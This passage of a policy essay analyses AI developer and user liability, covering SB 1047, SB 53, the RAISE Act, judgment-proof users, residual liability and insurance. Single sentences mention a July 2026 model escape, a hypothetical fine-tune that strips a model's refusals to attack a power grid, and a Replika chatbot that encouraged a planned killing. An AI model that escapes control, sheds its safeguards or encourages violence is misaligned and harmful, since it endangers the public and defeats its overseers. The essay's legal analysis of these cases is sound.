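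Evidence from other industries suggests that the effect of liability on innovation depends on how much it costs firms. Viscusi and Moore, in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), compared American manufacturers that faced different liability costs. Low and moderate costs were associated with more innovation, probably because firms redesigned their products to make them safer, while very high costs were associated with less. At the average cost in their sample, liability raised research spending relative to sales by about 15%.

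Galasso and Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), studied a case that looks more like AI. Around 1990, patients with failed medical implants began suing the large chemical companies that had supplied the plastics. Some suppliers stopped selling to implant makers, who could not easily replace them. Patenting of new implants then fell substantially compared with other medical devices, although the suppliers' own patenting did not change significantly. In 1998 Congress shielded suppliers of implant materials from most of these claims.

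An AI developer also sells one general product to thousands of trades, and might refuse to serve hospitals or chemical plants if each could bring it a ruinous lawsuit. But it has far more control over how the finished product behaves than a plastics maker does, because it can build a model to refuse dangerous jobs. Both studies concern physical goods, so they give a reason to avoid extreme liability but don't show where the limit lies for AI.

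### What developers might stop finding out

Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks and disclosing what they find. That is a problem for the central argument for developer liability, which is that developers know most about their models. An engineer's memo about a dangerous behaviour could become the best evidence in the victim's case. Under the AI LEAD Act, for example, a claim about missing warnings requires proof that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it.

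Strict liability should reduce this problem, because the victim no longer has to prove carelessness and the developer has a financial reason to find faults before they cause harm. Some of the problem would remain, since internal records could still help to prove that the model caused the injury. Weil accepts that, because much safety research benefits every developer, each company will do too little of it even if it expects to pay for its own accidents. Ramakrishnan concludes that governments or neutral experts need to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating the risks properly.

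### Paying for uses the developer didn't choose

Developers object that they can't control what people do with a general model. The developer in the bakery case had no way of knowing which warehouses store ammonia. Strict liability doesn't require that knowledge, because the developer can spread the cost of damages over all its customers through its prices. But if it doesn't know which customers are riskier, it charges the warehouse and a bookshop the same price, and the bookshop pays for some of the warehouse's risk.

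The warehouse would also have less reason to be careful. If the developer pays for every explosion, the manager gains little by choosing an assistant that requires approval before it changes safety equipment. The AI LEAD Act has this weakness because it lets a deployer that uses a system as intended leave the case whenever a solvent developer is available to pay. State negligence law could correct this, since the bill displaces only state laws that conflict with it. The bakery's staff might then sue the developer under the federal law and the warehouse under state law, which would give both defendants a reason to take care.

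## California's SB 1047 and the fight over developer liability

Congress has only debated developer liability, but in 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models liable for some catastrophes. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February. The Assembly approved it by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate then passed the amended version by 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

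Supporters and opponents both made claims that don't match the final text, partly because Wiener amended the bill heavily two weeks before the vote.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", whose training both took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became a developer in its own right if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would rise only with inflation.

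The bill was about "critical harms", which it defined as:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carries out or gives precise instructions for;
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime for a person;
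- other grave harms of comparable severity.

The $10 million bakery explosion would have fallen far short of the bill's damage threshold. The bill's definition of critical harm also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model from theft and misuse, and make sure it could shut the model down under SB 1047. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, it would also have needed a yearly outside audit.

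Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard, so a careful developer wouldn't have broken the law even if its model helped cause a disaster.

The shutdown duty covered training runs and any copies that the developer controlled. It didn't cover copies that other people had downloaded.

### Who could sue, and for how much

Only the state's Attorney General could sue a developer for breaching these duties. A court could impose civil penalties if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. For a first violation, the maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $200 million of computing to train, those maximums would be $20 million and $60 million.

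The bill capped only the penalties. The Attorney General could also seek damages, punitive damages, and a court order to stop a violation before anyone was hurt. The penalties would have gone to a state law-enforcement fund, but the bill didn't explain how damages would reach victims.

The bill would have barred developers from using contracts to shift this liability to customers in return for access to a model. That would have protected the three-person start-up whose supplier demands reimbursement for every claim, at least for claims under the bill.

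SB 1047 would not have given victims a new right to sue. Someone injured in an attack could still have brought a negligence claim under existing law, and the developer's published protocol would probably have been useful evidence.

### The claims about prison and lawsuits

Y Combinator, which funds start-ups, warned in a letter that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" (quoted in Geek News Central's *Little Tech Brings a Big Flex to Sacramento*, 2024). Earlier versions of the bill did require developers to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. But Wiener (2024) replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not have been a crime.

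The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2024) made a better version of the objection. It argued that an officer would have to swear to the size of harms that nobody knows how to measure, and that lawyers would advise listing every conceivable risk, which would make the certificates less informative. It is reasonable to object to swearing to guesses, but that doesn't make the claim about prison correct. The August amendments removed the perjury clause, and the final bill created no new criminal liability.

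The two sides also disagreed about lawsuits. Wiener pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer, whatever the model cost, and called the bill's liability much narrower than existing law. a16z answered that contracts between developers and users usually prevent negligence claims for purely financial loss. That is a fair point about customers, but somebody injured in an attack on a power grid has no contract with the developer. a16z's stronger argument was that the bill added new duties and a public official who could enforce them.

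Wiener also wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed the developer's failure. The bill's text at the time allowed large penalties when no harm had occurred, and even the final version required only an injury, property damage or an imminent risk.

### How the amendments changed liability

In July 2024 the AI developer Anthropic refused to support the bill unless Wiener changed it. Anthropic (2024) wanted the state to require each company to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, but to let the company decide what to put in it. If weaknesses in the protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had started it.

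The letter addressed the comparison between AI models and tools such as laptops. A court wouldn't blame a laptop's manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on the laptop, because the manufacturer can't realistically prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse, so Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable measures against it. Anthropic made this argument even though it was likely to be sued itself. But the proposal also suited Anthropic, which already had such a protocol and would have avoided a regulator with power over the protocol's contents.

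Wiener adopted many of the requests. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, set out the changes for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. The main ones for liability were these:

| | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable assurance" against critical harm | Reasonable care |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without harm | Only after harm or an imminent risk |
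| Statement of compliance | Under penalty of perjury | No perjury clause |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Existing state agency, overseen by a board |
| Fine-tuning that costs under $10 million | No permanent exemption | Never makes someone a developer |

The final bill also listed factors for courts to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care. They included the quality of the developer's protocol, whether the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models. The comparison would have raised the standard as the best companies improved, but it could have helped a careless developer defend itself if the whole industry was careless.

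Anthropic didn't get all the changes it wanted. The Attorney General could still seek a court order before any harm occurred, and the bill kept its identity checks on large computing customers. It required anyone who rented out enough computing power to train a covered model to record the customer's identity, payment details and internet addresses, and to keep the records for seven years. Buterin fears this sort of rule, although the bill imposed it directly and it would have affected few customers. The bill didn't require developers to identify the people who use their models.

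In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain of this.

### A stranger fine-tunes the model

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing to train a covered model and publishes the weights. A stranger spends $50,000 fine-tuning a copy to remove its refusals, then uses it to attack a regional power grid, causing $600 million of damage.

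The stranger would have had no duties under SB 1047, because the fine-tuning cost far less than $10 million, though existing criminal and tort law would still have applied to the attack. A business that only hosted the copy would also have had no duties as a developer.

The original developer's position is harder to work out because the bill defines "covered model derivative" strangely. The term includes unmodified copies and copies combined with other software, but it includes a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost *more* than $10 million. If 10²⁶ operations cost about $100 million, as the training thresholds suggest, only fine-tuning that cost roughly $10 million to $30 million would qualify. Read literally, the definition excludes the stranger's cheap copy.

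This looks like a drafting mistake. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, understood the amended bill to leave responsibility with the original model's developer when fine-tuning cost less than $10 million. Even with the mistake, the developer might still have been liable, because the bill also covered harm that the original model had materially enabled, and the stranger's copy couldn't have existed without that model. The developer also had to explain in its protocol how its tests dealt with later modifications, which the bill defined to include removing safeguards.

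The Attorney General would then have had to show that the model made a real difference. Calvin explained that the original developer would not have materially enabled the harm if the stranger could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

The other issue would have been whether the developer took reasonable care. If its own tests had shown that $50,000 of fine-tuning would turn the model into a capable attacker, and it had published the weights anyway, the Attorney General would have had a strong case for damages and a penalty of up to $20 million. If the developer had tested thoroughly and found no such danger, it would probably have won, and only the stranger would have been liable.

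Buterin's "tax on control" doesn't make clear whether a developer is liable for deciding to publish a model. Under SB 1047, that decision could itself have been a breach. A developer that instead sold fine-tuning as a service on its own servers would also have needed to be able to shut down the fine-tuned copy.

### What supporters and opponents argued

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

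Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who also has an AI start-up, published her objections nine days before the August amendments. Li (2024), in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, argued that no developer can predict every use of its model, and that liability for misuse would make developers defensive. Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, replied that the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few extremely serious harms, not the prediction of every use.

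Li also feared that a mandatory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that somebody could delete. Wiener answered that the shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. However, a16z had noticed that the early August text included this limit for modified copies but not for original models. The final bill included it for both.

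The duty to consider modified copies before release gave open-source developers a better reason to worry, since they can't control what happens to a published model. Some might have decided it was safer to keep their weights private. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reported that Wiener believed the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks without unduly burdening open source.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was more willing to accept a downside to the bill. He wrote that compliance would not be trivial for open models much more advanced than those of 2024 (Bengio, 2024, *Yoshua Bengio*). He thought a democratic process, not the most reckless company, should decide how much risk to accept. This is a good answer, but in giving it he concedes that the bill might have prevented some open releases.

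He also argued that companies shouldn't "grade their own homework", which drug and aircraft makers aren't allowed to do. Yet he praised the bill for relying on developers to assess their own risks. The bill's outside audits would have reduced this tension but not removed it, because developers would still have written their own protocols.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, wanted "legislation with real teeth", according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Wiener's office. He observed that nobody had predicted 40 years earlier how far AI would progress. The best reply is that this uncertainty also makes good rules hard to write. Anthropic used that reasoning to argue for liability after harm occurs rather than detailed requirements beforehand.

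OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because they affect national security, and warned that engineers would leave California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quoted Wiener's response that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Wiener had already argued that developers couldn't avoid the bill by moving away, since it would apply to any developer doing business in the state. The bill's text never included that condition, so courts would have had to decide how far the law reached.

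Bengio agreed that federal rules would be better, but expected Congress to remain gridlocked. Congress still hadn't passed a developer liability law by autumn 2026, and by then OpenAI was supporting state legislation in Illinois.

Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", KQED reported. Wiener answered that the bill mostly required the large laboratories to do safety testing they had already promised.

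Representative Zoe Lofgren objected more specifically, in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats, that the bill based liability on testing guidance that didn't yet exist. Supporters replied in *Setting the Record Straight* that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had issued guidance in July 2024, and that developers wouldn't have to follow it. The final text required them only to consider it. Lofgren still had a point, because without agreed tests a developer can't be sure what a court will find adequate. But any negligence claim against an AI company involves the same uncertainty, and the published protocols might gradually have supplied a standard.

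### Newsom's veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons for rejecting the bill. He argued that it covered too few models, because small specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. He also objected that it applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions" without considering whether anyone used the model in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. Wiener complained that Newsom had found the bill both too weak and too strong.

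The second reason looks like an argument for deployer liability, since the deployer chooses the setting. a16z had similarly argued that governments usually regulate technology when companies offer it to consumers, not while they develop it. According to Fortune (2024), Newsom wanted a future bill to focus on AI in high-risk environments and asked a group that included Li to propose safeguards.

But Newsom never mentioned liability, and his argument doesn't fit the harms that SB 1047 covered. Someone could ask a general chatbot for help with a biological weapon from home, and the danger would come from what the model can do, which the developer influences most. His first reason, about small models, would if anything justify covering more developers. His criticism supports giving deployers their own duties in hospitals, factories and hiring, but it is a weak reason to relieve developers of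 liability for catastrophes.

The complaint about basic functions also seems overstated. A developer would have had to write a protocol and commission audits even if its customers only used the model to summarise emails, but the law would not have made it pay for a bad summary.

### Buterin's verdict

Buterin disagreed with people who called SB 1047 a threat to open source. *d/acc* argues that the bill's cost thresholds limited it to the most powerful models, and that even Meta's open-weight Llama 3 was probably below them. He objected instead to the bill's focus on training costs, which he considered overfitted.

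He was right about the open models of 2024. The threshold for training a new covered model was 10²⁶ operations, and Wiener wrote that no publicly released model had reached it. In its letter to Wiener, a16z counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10²⁵ operations, including the largest Llama 3.1, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model.

This defence might not have lasted long. The same letter cites an estimate that the computing used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, a developer that had just passed 3 × 10²⁵ operations would reach about 1.2 × 10²⁶ within a year. The bill would then cover its next open model if the computing also cost more than $100 million.

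The overfitting criticism has held up better. The bill would not have covered DeepSeek's model, which cost $6 million to train, however capable it was. The July 2026 incident is some evidence for the threshold, though, because the escaped model belonged to OpenAI, one of the largest developers. SB 1047's duties began before training, so they would probably have applied to a model still in testing. Training cost seems a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but a reasonable sign that its developer can afford to test it and pay for harm.

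### SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Newsom signed a successor to the bill, SB 53, in September 2025. Wiener wrote it after a group of academics and industry experts Newsom had assembled recommended a policy of "trust but verify". The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 for requiring disclosure instead of "prescriptive technical mandates".

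SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops the $100 million test. It places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it depends less on what a particular model cost. It still does not cover a company that trains a capable model with much less computing.

The law has applied since January 2026, and the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care or its damages for harm, so an enforcement case would be about whether a company had published what the law requires and kept its promises.

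New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025. It takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law gives victims a new claim for damages. If the stranger attacked the power grid today, California could penalise the developer for breaking its own published framework, but the people harmed would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

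## Users who cannot pay for the harm they cause

Victims who win a negligence claim can collect only what the defendant can pay. The stranger who attacked the power grid spent $50,000 on fine-tuning and caused $600 million of damage, and would probably have had little left to give the victims. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) uses the term for anyone who can't pay the full damages, even if they can pay some of them.

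When users cannot pay in full for the harm they cause, their victims bear the rest of the loss. Shavell was more interested in how people act before an accident when they know they could never pay in full.

### Having little to lose

Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because they can't lose more than that. Shavell shows that such people take too little care, do too much of the risky activity and buy too little insurance.

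The warehouse in the earlier examples could pay for the explosion. Suppose instead that it is a small business with $50,000 that a court could take. The lock on the safety equipment is now an optional extra that costs the warehouse $20,000 a year, and it still cuts the yearly chance of a $10 million explosion from 1% to 0.2%. But the warehouse can lose only $50,000, so each year the lock saves it

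(1% − 0.2%) × $50,000 = $400

It won't spend $20,000 to save $400, even though the lock would prevent $80,000 of expected harm.

The choice between negligence and strict liability makes some difference here, as the table shows.

| What a court could take from the warehouse | What the lock saves it each year under strict liability | Under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $400 | $500 |
| $2.2 million | $17,600 | $22,000 |
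| $10 million | $80,000 | $100,000 |

The lock saves a warehouse more under negligence because a warehouse that has fitted it owes nothing if the explosion happens anyway. A warehouse worth $2.2 million would therefore buy the lock under negligence but not under strict liability. Shavell proves that this holds generally, which is a point in favour of negligence for medium-sized users. Neither rule gives a warehouse worth $50,000 much reason to buy the lock.

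Now suppose nobody sells a lock. The assistant saves the warehouse $60,000 a year on electricity and does $100,000 of expected harm, so a warehouse that could pay for the harm would stop using the assistant. The small warehouse expects to pay only $500 in damages, so it keeps using it. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

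Users' inability to pay for harm is a problem for the decentralist case, which relies on liability to make users prefer tools that ask before they act. A user who stands to lose only $50,000 has almost no reason to put up with the questions.

Such a user also has little reason to insure. Without the lock, full cover at a fair price would cost the warehouse $100,000 a year. Only $500 of that would protect the warehouse's own money, and the other $99,500 would pay for losses that otherwise fall on the bakery and its staff.

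### Making someone else pay the rest

*Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others* (Hay and Spier, 2005) examines whether the maker of a product should pay when a buyer hurts somebody else with it. At the time, shooting victims were suing gun makers, mostly without success. American courts had traditionally let victims recover damages from the maker if the product malfunctioned, such as when a car's brakes failed, but not if it worked as designed or the buyer caused the harm on purpose.

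Their mathematical model assumes that many makers compete, that buyers can see how safe each product is, and that makers can always pay. Makers can't control what buyers do after the sale. The maker spends x on the safety of each unit and the buyer takes care that costs y. Together these determine the chance of an injury, p. An injury does d of damage, of which the law makes the buyer pay c and the maker pay m. Competition pushes the price down to the maker's costs, including the damages it expects to pay:

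price = x + pm

The buyer pays this price, bears the cost of taking care, and expects to pay some damages too:

buyer's total cost = x + y + p(c + m)

If c and m add up to d, the buyer faces the full cost of the product to society, no matter how the law divides the damages. Buyers then purchase the right quantity, and makers compete to offer the safety features that keep the total cost down.

How liability is divided between buyer and maker still affects how carefully people use the product. Buyers have already paid for the product when they use it, so only the damages they would owe give them a reason to be careful. The best rule therefore makes the buyer pay as much of the damages as their assets allow and makes the maker pay the rest. Hay and Spier call this "residual-manufacturer liability".

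If every buyer can pay for the harm in full, the maker owes nothing and user liability alone produces the best possible result, so the model supports Buterin's first choice under these conditions. If buyers can't pay in full, the best of the strict liability rules is residual liability, under which the maker pays whatever the buyer can't. A buyer with little to lose will still be careless, but making the maker pay for all the harm would be worse, because the buyer would then lose nothing.

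In the warehouse case, the damages exceed the warehouse's assets by $9.95 million. If the developer owes that remainder, its expected liability is $99,500 a year without the lock and $19,900 with it. The lock costs $20,000 and saves the developer $79,600, so the developer has a good reason to make sure the warehouse gets one. It could refuse to license its model to a software firm that sells the assistant without a lock.

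The price of the assistant would then rise by $39,900 to cover the lock and the remaining damages, and the warehouse would expect to pay $100 in damages itself. Its total cost would be $40,000, the same as for a warehouse with $10 million under strict liability. The assistant would still be worth using because it saves $60,000 in electricity.

The software firm could owe the remainder first, with the developer paying only what the firm could not. That would probably suit this case better, because the firm can fit the lock most cheaply. Hay and Spier assume a single maker and leave open where the chain of responsibility should end. They ask whether the suppliers of the fertiliser, diesel fuel and rented truck that Timothy McVeigh used in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing should all have paid.

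The assumption that buyers can see how safe a product is fits AI poorly. If they can't, residual liability gives developers less reason to supply safe products to rich customers than to poor ones. A developer may have to pay for harm a poor customer causes, but it owes nothing when the customer can pay. It relies on rich customers to demand safety, and they may not know which model is safer. A large warehouse could therefore end up with a less safe assistant than a small one. This is a reason to keep some direct duty of care on developers even where the user can pay.

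### When customers differ

Hay and Spier also found that residual liability can do harm when some customers are much more dangerous than others. In their example, a product costs $10 to make. Of its potential buyers, 99% cause no harm and value it at $12.99. The other 1% cause $300 of harm each and value it at $310.01. None of them can pay damages.

Under user liability the product sells for $10 and everyone buys it. Under residual liability the maker must also cover an average of $3 in damages per customer, so it would have to charge $13, a cent more than the harmless customers will pay. They stop buying it, and the price rises to $310 because only the dangerous customers remain. Those customers still cause harm, and almost all the benefit of the product is lost.

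But residual liability works better than user liability if the dangerous customers are the first to leave when the price rises. It isn't obvious whether that would happen with AI. A spammer with thin profit margins might give up over a small price increase, while someone planning a large theft would hardly notice it. A developer could charge risky customers more, but it would have to find out who they are and what they do, which is what Buterin wants to prevent.

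Differences in wealth cause another problem for residual liability, under which a developer owes whatever its customers can't pay. The developer would like to charge poor customers more, but those customers would claim to be rich. In Hay and Spier's model, makers prevent this by selling solvent customers a product so safe, and so expensive, that the others gain nothing by pretending. Solvent customers end up paying for more safety than is worthwhile. Hay and Spier conclude that residual liability is better than user liability only if the share of insolvent customers is above some cutoff.

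### Whether solvent customers protect everyone else

Buterin answered the objection that some users cannot pay for the harm they cause by saying that the average customer is large enough to sue. He infers in *d/acc* that developers would still want to build products that customers can be confident won't expose them to large damages.

User liability gives solvent customers a reason to buy safer products, at least if they can recognise them. But Hay and Spier find that a competitive market under user liability supplies a safe product, which solvent customers buy, and a cheap, relatively dangerous one, which insolvent customers buy. A bakery next door to an insolvent warehouse is therefore still exposed to the dangerous product, even if the average warehouse is solvent.

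Buterin's reply is stronger when developers have a reason to sell everyone the same product. Suppose 80 large warehouses and 20 small ones use assistants built on the same model. If the lock costs $20,000 for each customer, a rival can win the 20 small warehouses by leaving it out. If the developer can instead train the model once to ask for approval before it touches safety equipment, removing that behavior for small customers saves nothing. The small warehouses then get a safer assistant because the large ones wanted it. Much AI safety work is like this, which is the best argument for Buterin's reply. Still, a small warehouse might switch off the approval requests if the software allows it, because answering them takes time.

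The reply works much less well for misuse. A safeguard against accidents prevents something the customer never wanted, but a fraudster wants a model that will write phishing emails, and a refusal makes the product useless to him. An honest accountancy firm has little reason to pay for that refusal, because it never meant to send phishing emails and wouldn't be liable for a stranger's. So customers won't pay for the safeguard, even if they are wealthy on average.

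Some customers would still pay for protection against misuse. A bank that offers a chatbot to the public might be held responsible for what strangers do with it, and an employer might worry about what its staff do. But Buterin's argument is mainly about accidents. He writes that tools which respond to their users would not do anything catastrophic "unless the user wanted them to", and some users will want them to.

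Residual liability can fill part of this gap, since Hay and Spier's model also covers intentional harm. If a fraudster with $50,000 does $1 million of damage, the developer owes the remaining $950,000. This gives the developer a reason to build a safeguard that no customer would pay for. Hay and Spier add that similar results hold for users who have money but are unlikely to be held responsible.

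Residual liability would be a natural way to complete Buterin's proposal, because it keeps the user liable first and sets what the other parties owe. It would also place a heavier burden on developers than his tax on control. A developer would owe the unpaid damages no matter how careful it had been, unless the law combined the rule with negligence. Hay and Spier discuss a negligence rule for makers mainly as a supplement to taxes on dangerous products.

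They also warn that the unpaid damages must be large enough to justify the cost of the extra lawsuits. That probably rules out residual liability for small harms, where lawyers would take most of the money.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

A law could instead require users to buy insurance, as most American states required of car owners when Shavell wrote. An insurer would charge the small warehouse $100,000 a year without the lock and $20,000 with it. The warehouse would fit the lock, pay $40,000 in total for the lock and the insurance, and still gain $20,000 from the assistant. The bakery's staff would receive full compensation.

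This works because the insurer can check whether the lock is there. It can't easily check whether the manager reads the approval requests or just clicks "yes". Shavell finds that if insurers can't observe care at all, people with full cover take none. Without insurance, they would at least worry about losing their own assets. He gives the example of an electricity company worth $200 million that must buy $1 billion of cover for its nuclear plant. Once insured, it may decide not to pay for better training or more frequent inspections. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this would make people careless.

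If the insurer couldn't verify even the lock, it would expect the warehouse to skip it and would charge $100,000. The warehouse would then give up the assistant, even though it would have been worth using with the lock.

AI systems can record what their users ask and approve, so insurers might be able to judge how careful those users are better than they can judge drivers. But those records are surveillance, and to a decentralist, an insurer that demands them is no better than a developer that does.

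Hay and Spier add that compulsory insurance doesn't by itself make developers design safer products. That objection would be weaker if insurers charged less for safer models, but to do that they would need enough claims to compare models, which they wouldn't have for new systems.

The other difficulty is deciding who must buy insurance. Requiring it makes sense for a business that lets an AI agent run industrial machinery, but not for everyone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. The European Parliament's 2020 draft required insurance only from operators of listed high-risk systems.

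Requiring a minimum level of assets is a cruder solution. If the law allowed only companies with $10 million to use the assistant, every remaining user could pay for an explosion. But it would exclude the small warehouse, which could have fitted the lock, covered the $20,000 of remaining expected harm and still gained from using the assistant. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, criticizes both asset and insurance requirements because either can exclude people with few assets. A wealth test for using AI would be close to the worst outcome for someone who wants ordinary people to have powerful tools.

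Shavell's 1986 paper also considers safety regulation and criminal punishment. A rule that every warehouse must have the lock would work even on a warehouse with no money, if the regulator knew the lock was needed. But the rule wouldn't make the warehouse pay for the remaining risk, so there would still be too many assistants in dangerous places. The threat of prison deters people who have no assets to lose, but prison is expensive and seems out of proportion to forgetting to install a $20,000 lock.

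Victims can insure themselves too, as some drivers do against uninsured motorists. New York and New Jersey set up public funds for road accident victims who couldn't collect the damages they were owed. A similar fund could pay the bakery's staff, but it would give neither the warehouse nor the developer a reason to prevent the explosion.

Compulsory insurance therefore looks best for businesses whose precautions an insurer can check. Residual liability looks best for the many users who can't reasonably be required to buy insurance, but it works only if the developer has enough money to pay.

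### Developers who cannot pay either

Character.AI, whose chatbots several families blamed for their children's suicides or self-harm, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reported that the company had more than $50 million of debt.

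Lawsuits were only part of Character.AI's trouble. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing figures from 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8–9 million a month in August. Between January and August it spent $56.1 million on computing, and its total revenue had never exceeded $5.3 million in a month. It would probably have struggled even without the lawsuits, so its failure is weaker evidence that liability ruins AI companies than that a company valued at $1 billion, as this one was in 2023, can have little money to pay victims three years later.

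At an auction in December, a company called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million in cash and other consideration for the Character.ai platform. Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the intellectual property and for certain legal claims, as Character.ai reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the platform bid was cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The two bids total less than $45 million in cash. That wouldn't cover even the debt, and anyone awarded damages would have to share it with the other creditors.

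The company asked the court to let it sell its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court approves those terms at the hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December, the chatbots will keep running under a new owner that generally won't owe the old company's debts. People harmed before the sale would have to claim against whatever money the old company has left. Bankruptcy sales usually work this way because few buyers would pay for a business that came with unknown lawsuits.

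Shavell's reasoning applies to a developer that expects to run out of money within months as well as to a small warehouse. Such a developer loses little more if it also owes damages, so liability gives it less reason to be careful at a time when it is looking for costs to cut. A rich developer could also put a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets. Courts sometimes let victims sue the parent company in such cases, and Shavell lists this among the possible remedies.

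Start-ups may never have enough assets for residual liability to work. Suppose the developer behind the warehouse assistant has $1 million. The lock would cut its expected loss from $10,000 a year to $2,000, so it wouldn't pay $20,000 for it. It would need about $2.5 million in assets for the lock to be worth buying. The largest developers face the same problem with losses that exceed any company's assets.

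A small developer with many customers faces more risk. Suppose an open-source group has $200,000, 100 warehouses use its model, and each warehouse has a 1% chance of an explosion each year. The chance of at least one explosion in a year is then about 63%. A safeguard that lowers each warehouse's risk to 0.2% would cut that to about 18%, saving the group roughly $90,000 a year in expected losses. If training the safeguard into the model costs $20,000 once, the safeguard is worth the money. A group of volunteers with no money would still have no financial reason to add it.

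Even the group with $200,000 might stop publishing its model instead. In Hay and Spier's analysis, makers raise their prices to cover the damages they expect to pay, but a model that anyone can download for free has no price. A business that charges for hosting or adapting the model could add the cost to its fees, so it makes more sense for that business to owe the damages the user cannot pay. If the warehouse downloads the model and runs it itself, the bakery's staff can collect only the warehouse's $50,000 and perhaps the group's $200,000 for $10 million of harm.

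## Deliberate misuse and attackers who cannot be found

User liability suits defendants like the warehouse manager, who never wanted an explosion and whom the bakery's staff can find. Damages give such defendants one more reason to avoid an accident. Someone who uses a model to rob a hospital wants the money, accepts the harm, and has probably thought about how to avoid getting caught. Damages deter that person only if victims can find them, bring them to court and collect.

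### What the law can do to the attacker

User liability works best against an identifiable, wealthy attacker. Suppose an established company tells an AI agent to steal a rival's customer records. The rival can recover its losses and perhaps punitive damages from the company, so nobody else needs to pay, and prosecutors can charge the managers who gave the order. But rich companies have a lot to lose, so they are probably a small share of those who mean harm.

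If the attacker is dead, victims can sue the estate, but there is nobody left to prosecute. The threat of either does little to deter a killer who expects to die. An attacker who survives can go to prison, which protects other people, but the victims are rarely compensated. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders couldn't pay.

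Criminal law worked as intended in *R v Chail*, an English case that Krook (2026) recounts in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. A young man told a companion chatbot on the app Replika that he meant to kill Queen Elizabeth II, and it encouraged him. Police arrested him on the grounds of a royal residence before he hurt anyone. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime, but didn't focus on whether anyone was liable for the app. There was little reason to ask who should pay compensation, because no one had been injured.

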